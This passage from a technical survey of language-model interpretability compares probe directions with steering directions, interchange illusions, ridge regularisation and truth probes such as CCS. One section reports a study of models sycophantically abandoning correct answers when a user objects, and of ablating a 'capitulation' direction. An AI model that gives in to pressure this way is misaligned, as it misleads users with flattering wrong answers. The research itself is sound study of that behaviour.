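The output changes exactly as it would if the model read its value from u, even though the model computes its output using the third coordinate, which u does not include. The interchange moves information about x′ from the disconnected coordinate into the dormant one. A probe would also decode x perfectly along u.

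Replacing the first two coordinates entirely exposes the problem, because the result is (x′, 0, x) and the output stays at x. When an interchange along one direction changes the output more than replacing the larger part of the activation that contains it, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also found such directions in real models, on the task with John and Mary and on factual recall. They connect the effect to Hase and colleagues' finding that fact edits can succeed at layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

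In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute Makelov and colleagues' diagnosis. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition may reject a direction that describes the model well. They also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

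Both sides agree that such an interchange changes the output. They disagree about when this shows that the model itself represents the value along the direction. The three-coordinate network shows that a successful interchange isn't enough evidence on its own. Evidence on how often DAS goes wrong in real models has to come from inputs and tasks not used in the training.

### Completeness, selectivity and controls

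An ideal intervention changes all of the model's information about the chosen property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues call these two aims completeness and selectivity. (This selectivity is different from the one Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.) Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) turn them into measurements in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, and combine them in a harmonic mean:

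reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 thus has a reliability of 0.64. All the methods they compared gave up some completeness for selectivity, or the reverse. Non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones, and the more complete and reliable interventions affected the models' behaviour more. An incomplete erasure can therefore make a property look unimportant even though the model still uses what remains of it.

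Several controls help to tell a specific effect from general disturbance. The most common is to repeat the edit along random directions, with the same length of push or the same number of erased dimensions. This can be too easy to pass, because a random direction usually contains little of what makes activations differ. *Causal Tongue-Tie* illustrates this with a stricter control, a direction obtained by the same procedure from nonsense prompts. Erasing it reduced the difference between paired predictions by 31.7%, whereas a random direction had almost no effect. Another demanding comparison uses the direction v of some other property, with its overlap removed:

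v′ = v − (u · v)u

Pushing the activation equally far along v′ then shows the effect of a meaningful edit that leaves the chosen component unchanged.

To test for side effects, a researcher can apply the birth-year edit to text unrelated to dates, compare the next-token probabilities with and without the edit, and discard any edit strength that changes them by more than a preset limit. The share of valid answers also matters. If an edit turns 70 of 100 answers into gibberish and the other 30 give later years, an average over only those 30 will make the edit look fully successful.

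The size of the edit should stay within the range that real inputs produce. An interchange keeps the component itself in that range, though its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Steering does not guarantee this. Heinzerling and Inui limited α to the observed range, but edits accumulate in the residual stream, so edits at five successive layers can together push an activation further than any single edit would.

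Finally, the researcher should vary the strength of the push and plot the response. If the push raises the probe's reading by 20 years, a model that uses the direction should give a year about 20 years later, and half the push should produce about half the change. The same plot for a random direction and for v′ shows how much movement to expect without the value. The model's answers for Popper stay at 1902 for small positive pushes and then jump to 1929, so only an average over many people can show whether the response is gradual.

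## Why the direction that reads best is often not the one that acts

If shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction doesn't change the answer, the model may still be using the value, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. A probe is trained only to predict the value accurately, so the direction that predicts best can point far away from any direction that affects the output.

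### Reading past the noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, and a second records only the same interference. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear decoder gives the two sensors equal and opposite weights, even though the second records no signal. A researcher can use the weights to extract the signal but not to find where it is, which matters to a surgeon deciding what tissue to remove.

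A two-number activation shows the same thing for probes. Suppose the class averages differ by δ = (3, 1), and within each class the two numbers vary independently and normally, with variances of 9 and 1. The linear discriminant divides each difference by the variance, which gives (3/9, 1/1) = (1/3, 1). The cosine of its angle with the mean difference is 0.6, so the two directions are about 53 degrees apart. If d is the gap between the class averages along a direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

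| Direction | Gap | Standard deviation | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (3, 1) | 10 | 9.06 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Discriminant, (1/3, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The discriminant reads better because it gives less weight to the noisy first number. But adding the mean difference to an activation moves it by (3, 1), while an equally long push along the discriminant moves it by (1, 3). If the model's later layers use only the first number, the push along the discriminant has a third of the effect.

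These statistics don't determine which push has the stronger effect, since a model that used only the second number would respond more to the discriminant. The advantage of the mean difference δ is that adding it to an activation has the same average effect on any linear readout as switching the class. For a readout r, the average outputs for the two classes differ by r · δ, and adding δ changes the output by exactly that amount. This guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear layers. The push also includes confounders, so if the true statements in a dataset tend to be longer, adding δ will make the activation look like that of a longer statement.

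Haufe and colleagues multiply a decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations to recover the pattern that the signal produces. For the discriminant, this gives back the mean difference.

### How least squares comes to point at noise

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an unregularised regression can go much further wrong than the discriminant in this example. Their argument uses the principal components of the activations as axes. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the fit splits into a separate problem for each one. If zⱼ is example j's coordinate along one component and fⱼ is the target, both with their averages subtracted, the weight on that component follows the ridge formula for a single input number, w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ). Dividing top and bottom by the number of examples n gives

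w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ = 0 is ordinary least squares. Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. Its covariance in a finite sample will still not be exactly zero. The typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Least squares divides this by σ_v², so the typical weight is σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as the component gets quieter.

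With 8,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1 and a noise component with a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance covariance is about 0.00011. The table compares this component with an invented one that has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.2 with the target:

| Component | Covariance | Weight, least squares | Weight, ridge with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
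| Informative | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.076 |

Least squares gives the noise eleven times as much weight as the information. This barely affects the predictions, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01. But the direction depends only on the weights, so it points mostly along the noise. An activation may have thousands of components, many of which vary little, and together these can dominate the direction.

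The ridge penalty keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n, here 1.25. Raising λ further brings the weights closer to proportional to the covariances, so a component that varies a lot but is unrelated to the target still gets no weight.

### Birth years again, and a toy model

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on birth years in Llama 2 7B, where Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that changing activations along some directions changes the answer. They used 8,000 prompts that give a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the model's next token is the decade. In each interchange, they took two people and replaced one person's component along a single direction with that of the other, the source person, at the last token of the name in layer 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared error, in decades, between the model's expected decade after the interchange and the source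 person's birth decade. The probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the birth year, with birth years scaled to a variance of 1.

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The three directions rank in opposite orders in the first two columns. The least-squares direction has the lowest probe loss, but interchanging it leaves the intervention loss at 13.7, the same as making no change. The DAS direction, which was trained for its effect on the answer, has the lowest intervention loss but accounts for less than a third of the variance in birth years. Emneby and colleagues fitted the ridge probes without interventions and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen values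 of λ, yet the chosen probe came fairly close to DAS.

Control is still only partial. An intervention loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 decades, against 3.7 without any edit.

Overfitting explains part of the reversal in Llama. When the researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the data, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss was 0.27 and 0.28. A researcher who compared the probes on held-out data would have preferred the ridge probe anyway.

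On a toy model, however, held-out accuracy did not reveal which probe would fail at steering. Other researchers had trained this small transformer to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track how likely each state is, and one can calculate both these probabilities and the correct predictions exactly. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet steering with it had virtually no effect. With probes fitted on every sequence of up to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling noise, the intervention loss was 0.214 for least squares, 0.0020 for ridge and 0.0019 for DAS.

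A single component held 91.5% of the toy probe's squared weight, but its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸, which is a standard deviation of about a billionth. Rounding error might account for variation that small, though Emneby and colleagues leave the cause open. The probe's useful signal comes from the other components, which hold the remaining 8.5% of the squared weight.

They also tested whether components that do nothing individually might work in combination, by letting DAS search for an effective direction among the 100 components of Llama's activations with the largest least-squares weights. It found none, but the search was not exhaustive, because those 100 held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression does not appear to succeed merely by favouring high variance, since the chosen ridge direction largely ignores Llama's strongest principal component, whose variance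 of 25,570 is about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

The least-squares direction is "inert" only in the sense that natural variation along it doesn't affect the answer. An interchange moves the activation only as far as two real people differ along a direction, and in Llama that distance is typically about 13 times shorter for least squares than for ridge. A much longer push might change the answer, but it would take the activation outside the range of real inputs.

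The theory explains why least squares fails, but it doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the directions a model uses. The evidence that it does comes from two models, and Emneby and colleagues chose λ on the same data they used to report the intervention loss. They compared a dozen values of λ, so this probably makes the ridge probe look only slightly better than it is.

### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

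For yes/no labels, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, rescaled to length 1

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the spread within each class, and as λ grows the direction turns towards the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-number example τ is 5, and the direction at λ = τ lies 19 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.81.

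A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same small amount on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. This keeps a direction from looking more effective only because it disturbs the model more, at least on neutral text.

They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and measured how much a push raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they added "Overall, the experience was" to the start of a Yelp review and measured the shift from negative to positive words. The ranges in the table cover every tested direction within one standard error of the best.

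| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, as a share of the mean difference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

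In all six cases, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is. The best probes have AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference barely detects either concept (0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment), but steering along it still changes the output.

A simple calculation reproduces much of this by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. Directions near the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, so the calculation predicts that most of the effect disappears. It correctly located the best steering range in all six cases, but it underestimated the effect for Gemma and for some of the sentiment results, so other components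 of the push must matter there.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The separation held in 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference doesn't steer at all. Four of the 59 counted even though their best ranges for probing and steering overlapped, because the steering range extended further towards the mean difference.

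The exact location of the steering optimum is much less stable:

- **Texts.** For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect than the mean difference. But the probe had read up to 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained only the first 24 and the added phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.
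- **Layer.** For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference at the main layer, though some did at other layers, including most of the later ones in Qwen.
- **Type of push.** Rotating the activation towards a direction instead of adding the direction favoured intermediate directions for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen. The rotation also acted more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral text for those directions, so the comparison was not quite equal. For sentiment in the same two models, rotation didn't produce enough side effects to allow the comparison.

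The contrast between the two directions was weaker for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards saying that they didn't know an answer. In Llama, the probe direction led to fewer such replies than the mean difference did, but in Qwen and Gemma it led to about as many.

The measure of truthfulness is also limited, because the gap between two answers' log-probabilities can change without changing which answer the model gives. The directions come from closed-form formulas, so the results may not apply to a logistic probe trained on the same data.

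Reading and acting directions also behave differently when transferred between models. If a matrix M converts model A's activations into approximate activations of model B, a push δ in A becomes Mδ in B. A probe with weights w instead needs a matrix N from B to A. Its score w · h_A is about w · (N h_B), so its weights in B are Nᵀw. With such maps fitted on neutral text, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, and transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases, but its lead is less clear on a scale that doesn't flatten out near perfect scores (9 of 12). Errors in the maps may also explain some of the loss in steering.

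### Does a higher score predict a stronger effect?

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, draw what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that probe quality predicts whether a direction matters. They asked models trivia questions, then had a user object to correct answers with remarks like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" From questions where the same model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't, they computed the mean difference between the two outcomes. Before collecting data, they decided that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions to count as usable. They then projected directions out of every layer in three models and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer:

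| Model | AUROC | Switches before | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the third direction had a detectable effect, removing about a quarter of the switches. The first direction scored above its shuffled-label control, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have accepted it.

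This doesn't conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's result. They compared many directions in one model, while Aamir and Bin Adil compared the same kind of direction across models. A mean difference that doesn't separate the outcomes may be mostly noise, in which case removing it should have no effect. But three models are too few to establish a threshold, and Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which steers despite an AUROC of 0.596, suggests that there is no general threshold.

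The individual results are also uncertain. The interval for the smallest model includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may have an effect that the test was too small to detect. In Llama, 13% of the responses fell into repetition both with and without the edit. A direction from the 14B Qwen model passed with an AUROC of 0.720, but the researchers postponed ablating it to save money. They used the failing direction in the smallest model as their negative control, which doesn't show what removing a random direction from the 7B model would do.

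### Comparing methods on both tasks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods separately on detecting a concept and on steering towards it. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer full of the concept but rated 0 for fluency scored 0 overall.

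Methods that read activations, including the mean difference, were best at detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer the model, followed by finetuning. Sadeghi and Becker summarise the benchmark as showing that linear probes and mean differences can detect equally well but steer differently.

The mean difference's strong detection results in *AxBench* seem to conflict with its poor AUROCs in Sadeghi and Becker's study. At least two differences between the tests could explain this. *AxBench* used only 144 examples, which gives a method less data for learning how activations vary within a class. It also scored each text by its highest-scoring token, whereas Sadeghi and Becker used only the last token.

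Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction for both tasks at once. Their method, ReFT-r1, uses a joint loss for detecting the concept and producing text that contains it. The method was competitive on both tests, so one direction can do both tasks reasonably well when it is trained for both.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tests. These networks learn without labels to break activations into many features, each of which is rarely active. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes their low ranking and argues that they can outperform simple baselines at steering.

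### Used but hard to read

A model can also rely on activations from which a probe can hardly recover the value. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tokens, finetuned to count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered objects strongly changed the model's count, although linear probes decoded the count poorly from them. In the last layer, probes decoded the count well from those tokens but patching them did nothing, so a researcher who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have picked the wrong layer.

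*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar case in layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, where the direction with the strongest effect under intervention distinguished two kinds of task with only 0.540 accuracy. Random directions averaged 0.825 because the tasks' wording made the two kinds very easy to distinguish, but none of 100 random directions matched its effect under intervention.

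In the two-number example, if the first number had a variance of 900 instead of 9, it would separate the classes with an AUROC of only 0.53. But if a third number contained the same noise and the model subtracted it from the first, the model could still distinguish the classes easily. Adding 3 to the first number would also change the model's output as much as before.

A probe with access to the whole activation can also miss a cause because another feature makes it redundant for prediction. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives the example of a feature that affects a response only through a second feature. Once a decoder has the second feature, the first adds nothing to its predictions, so the decoder can give the first no weight even though it is a cause.

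### Choosing the penalty by its effect

Gurnee and Tegmark chose their ridge penalty by how well the probe predicted held-out examples, which is the right criterion for a probe that only has to detect something. If the direction will be used to intervene on the model, Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with a wide range of penalties λ, running the same intervention with each, and keeping the one whose effect is closest to the intended change. In their experiments, the probe loss on the fitted data rose steadily with λ, while the intervention loss fell and then rose, so an intermediate penalty worked best for intervention. The variance along the direction can't replace the intervention test, because it keeps rising with λ even after the intervention loss starts to increase.

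The comparison should include the limit of very large λ, which is the mean difference for yes/no labels and the vector of covariances for a numerical value. It should also hold side effects equal, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and the final effect should be measured on examples not used to choose λ. Picking one of a dozen probes carries a much lower risk of a misleading result than DAS, which searches every direction and may find a dormant pathway. Emneby and colleagues tested their rule only on regression probes and left logistic probes, the usual choice for labels such as true and false, to later work.

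## Training a probe to separate true statements from false ones

Truth is a yes/no label, so researchers can use the same estimators as for any other yes/no label. Choosing the statements is harder, because true and false sentences nearly always differ in something besides truth, and a probe can learn that difference instead.

### The statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, kept to short, unambiguous factual claims that a model very probably knows. Their "cities" set fills in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". One of the true statements places Sevastopol in Ukraine, and one of the false ones places Baghdad in China. (Even here "unambiguous" is relative, since Russia annexed Sevastopol in 2014.)

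Marks and Tegmark used only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, and excluded city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list. They wrote one true and one false statement for each city, so the city's name alone doesn't reveal the label, but the country's name still could. If a fifth of the cities were Chinese and the false countries were drawn evenly from a list of a hundred, about 95% of the sentences ending in "China" would be true. To prevent this, they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements.

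Other sets vary the topic and the wording:

| Set | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false |
| Numbers | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]. | true if both parts are |

Each part of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so half of the conjunctions are true. The negated sets help separate truth from likelihood. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability Llama 2 70B assigns it is 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for negated ones, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also made a control set of 10,000 texts that state no fact and end in either a likely or an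 unlikely token.

Truth labels are unreliable training targets for facts the model hasn't learned. "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" is true, but the activations of a model that never learned where the company is based can't reflect that. Suppose a model has learned 80% of the facts in a dataset. A probe that reads its knowledge perfectly will classify those correctly and guess half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 90%, and the missing ten points will look like a fault in the probe. During training, the probe can fit the unlearned statements only by memorising them or by picking up something else that correlates with the labels. If the model has learned a fact incorrectly, the label is the opposite of what a probe for belief should read.

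Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, filter out such facts with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. They fill the template with every possible answer, rank the resulting sentences, and keep the fact only if the true version is among the most probable. They also favour plausible false versions over absurd ones. The drawback is that the filter uses likelihood as a stand-in for knowledge, so it selects true statements for being likely.

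### Contrast-consistent search

The earliest of the well-known methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to recover knowledge from a model even where people can't check the answer. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts from yes/no questions and writes each one out with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records the activation at the last token of each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word, so the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe with a sigmoid then turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the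 "No" version are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The term on the left is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence loss on the right penalises the smaller of the two probabilities for being above zero. Some examples show how the terms work together:

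| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the confidence loss isn't enough by itself either, since a probe that calls everything false would satisfy it.

After training, the probe answers "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which answers are "Yes" and which are "No". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set.

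They tested CCS on ten datasets, most of which ask for something other than world knowledge, such as whether a review is positive. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so this evidence that CCS reads something other than the output comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

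### What else satisfies the loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss is not specific to truth. Take any yes/no property h of a question, coded as 1 or 0, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe can therefore reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature that flips between the two versions of a question.

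In one of their experiments, each prompt contained a film review and the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The researchers chose her opinion at random. The prompt then ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Now consider a probe that detects only whether this ending agrees with Alice:

| Alice's opinion | p⁺ (ending "positive") | p⁻ (ending "negative") | Loss |
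|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that predicts Alice's opinion has a perfect loss regardless of the review's sentiment. CCS found such probes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may not represent her opinion itself, since detecting whether the same word occurs twice would give the same result.

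The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given feature, and even when one can, training may not find it. CCS seems to find whichever feature stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues found that it made similar predictions to a method that ignores the consistency loss and takes the strongest principal component of the differences between paired activations. CCS thus depends on truth being the most prominent difference left after normalisation has removed the effect of the final word, an assumption that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also identifies. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout the experiments, so the correct answers were still decodable.

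### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Meanwhile, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had gone back to training a probe on labeled statements. They collected true and false statements on six topics, including cities and chemical elements, and made most of the false ones by substituting a random wrong answer, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Their probe takes the activation at the last token and passes it through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. On Llama 2 7B, the probe has more than a million adjustable weights, so its success doesn't show that the model represents truth along a single direction.

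To keep the probe from learning a topic's vocabulary, Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. They also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, had generated itself and that three people had checked. The table gives their accuracies in percent, which Servedio and colleagues later reproduced to within about two points:

| Layer (of 32) | Llama 2 7B, new topic | OPT-6.7B, new topic | Sentences generated by OPT |
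|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.0 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| 20 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 60.3 |
| 24 | 76.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 |
| 28 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| 32 | 71.1 | 64.5 | 61.9 |

The same classifier trained on BERT's activations reached only 54.3% accuracy on new topics, so a statement's wording alone is a poor predictor of whether it is true. Asking the models directly whether statements were true gave at most 56% accuracy.

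Accuracy was much lower on the generated sentences, where the late layers did best. Part of the problem was the threshold. At layer 28, where the AUROC was 0.76, raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy from 63.6% to 71.3%. The probe had been giving generated sentences high scores in general, perhaps because its training set contained absurd falsehoods like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and a model's own mistakes tend to be more plausible. The training statements were also all affirmative, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that the classifier failed on negated ones. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each answer and picking the one with the highest score.

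### Choosing the site by patching

Azaria and Mitchell used activations from the last token and compared five layers. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to probe. They gave Llama 2 a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations, one location at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each copy shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

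Copying activations had a strong effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the activation presumably identifies the city. The second was the end of the prompt, where the activation encodes the answer, since converting it into tokens gives words like "true". The third was the statement's last word and the full stop after it, where Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model represents whether the statement is true. They used the activation at the full stop, from the latest layer where copying it had a strong effect, which was layer 15 in Llama 2 13B. Activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that all the sentences ending in "China" were together.

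The choice to probe at the full stop rests on an inference from the patching results. A patch there carries over everything that differs between the Chicago and Toronto sentences, and that difference might be only that Toronto and Canada go together. The model also had to give a verdict in the patching experiment, whereas Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on bare statements. In the 70B model, the effect at the full stop appeared for cities but not for Spanish words.

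### How scale changes the structure

In activations from these sites, the top two principal components separated true from false statements within each curated dataset in the 13B and 70B models. Whether different datasets separated along the same direction depended on model size. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated by truth but in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

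Similarly, in the 13B model, the directions separating true from false statements for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and nearly the same in still later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations represent both truth and a simpler feature, such as close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

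A small calculation shows how this would produce the rotation. Suppose true and false statements differ by t along a truth direction, and by a along a perpendicular direction for association. The mean difference is (t, a) for plain statements and (t, −a) for negated ones, where the true statements are those with the weaker association. The cosine of the angle between them is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

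This value is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when truth and association are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. Averaging the two mean differences gives (t, 0), so training on statements together with their negations can cancel the association.

Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference as their probe, a method they call mass-mean probing. They chose it because, as with steering, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the feature's own to avoid interference from other features. They apply the linear discriminant's covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. A 2023 workshop abstract of *The Geometry of Truth* claimed that the mean difference generalises better than other probes. The full paper claims only that it does about as well in the larger models, though adding the mean-difference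 direction to the activations usually changed the model's verdicts more than adding the other probes' directions did.

### Why a truth direction would form

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to mark statements as true or false, though next-token prediction doesn't directly require it, because true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so recognising the first claim as false helps a model predict the next.

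Their direct evidence for this pattern is weak. In 2,913 annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). But this label means that the text presents an event as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would also count.

The theory itself is easiest to follow in their toy dataset. Every example has the form x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Italy Rome", and each subject x has one correct attribute g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the pairs but ignores whether the first was correct can give the correct y′ a probability of only about ρ. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain after a correct one and spread its probability over all attributes after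 a wrong one. When there are many attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one attention layer, no MLP block and a separate coordinate for each token. Attention averages over all the tokens so far, and training changes only the matrix that determines what each token contributes. In idealised form, the contributions are:

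- **"France"** adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts "France".
- **"Paris"** adds "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris".
- **"Rome"** adds "Italy" and subtracts the prediction of "Rome".

After "France Paris", everything cancels. After "France Rome", four terms are left over, which makes the activation longer.

Before any rescaling, a linear probe can't separate the true pairs from the false ones. The activation at the attribute is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. The activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any linear score then has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

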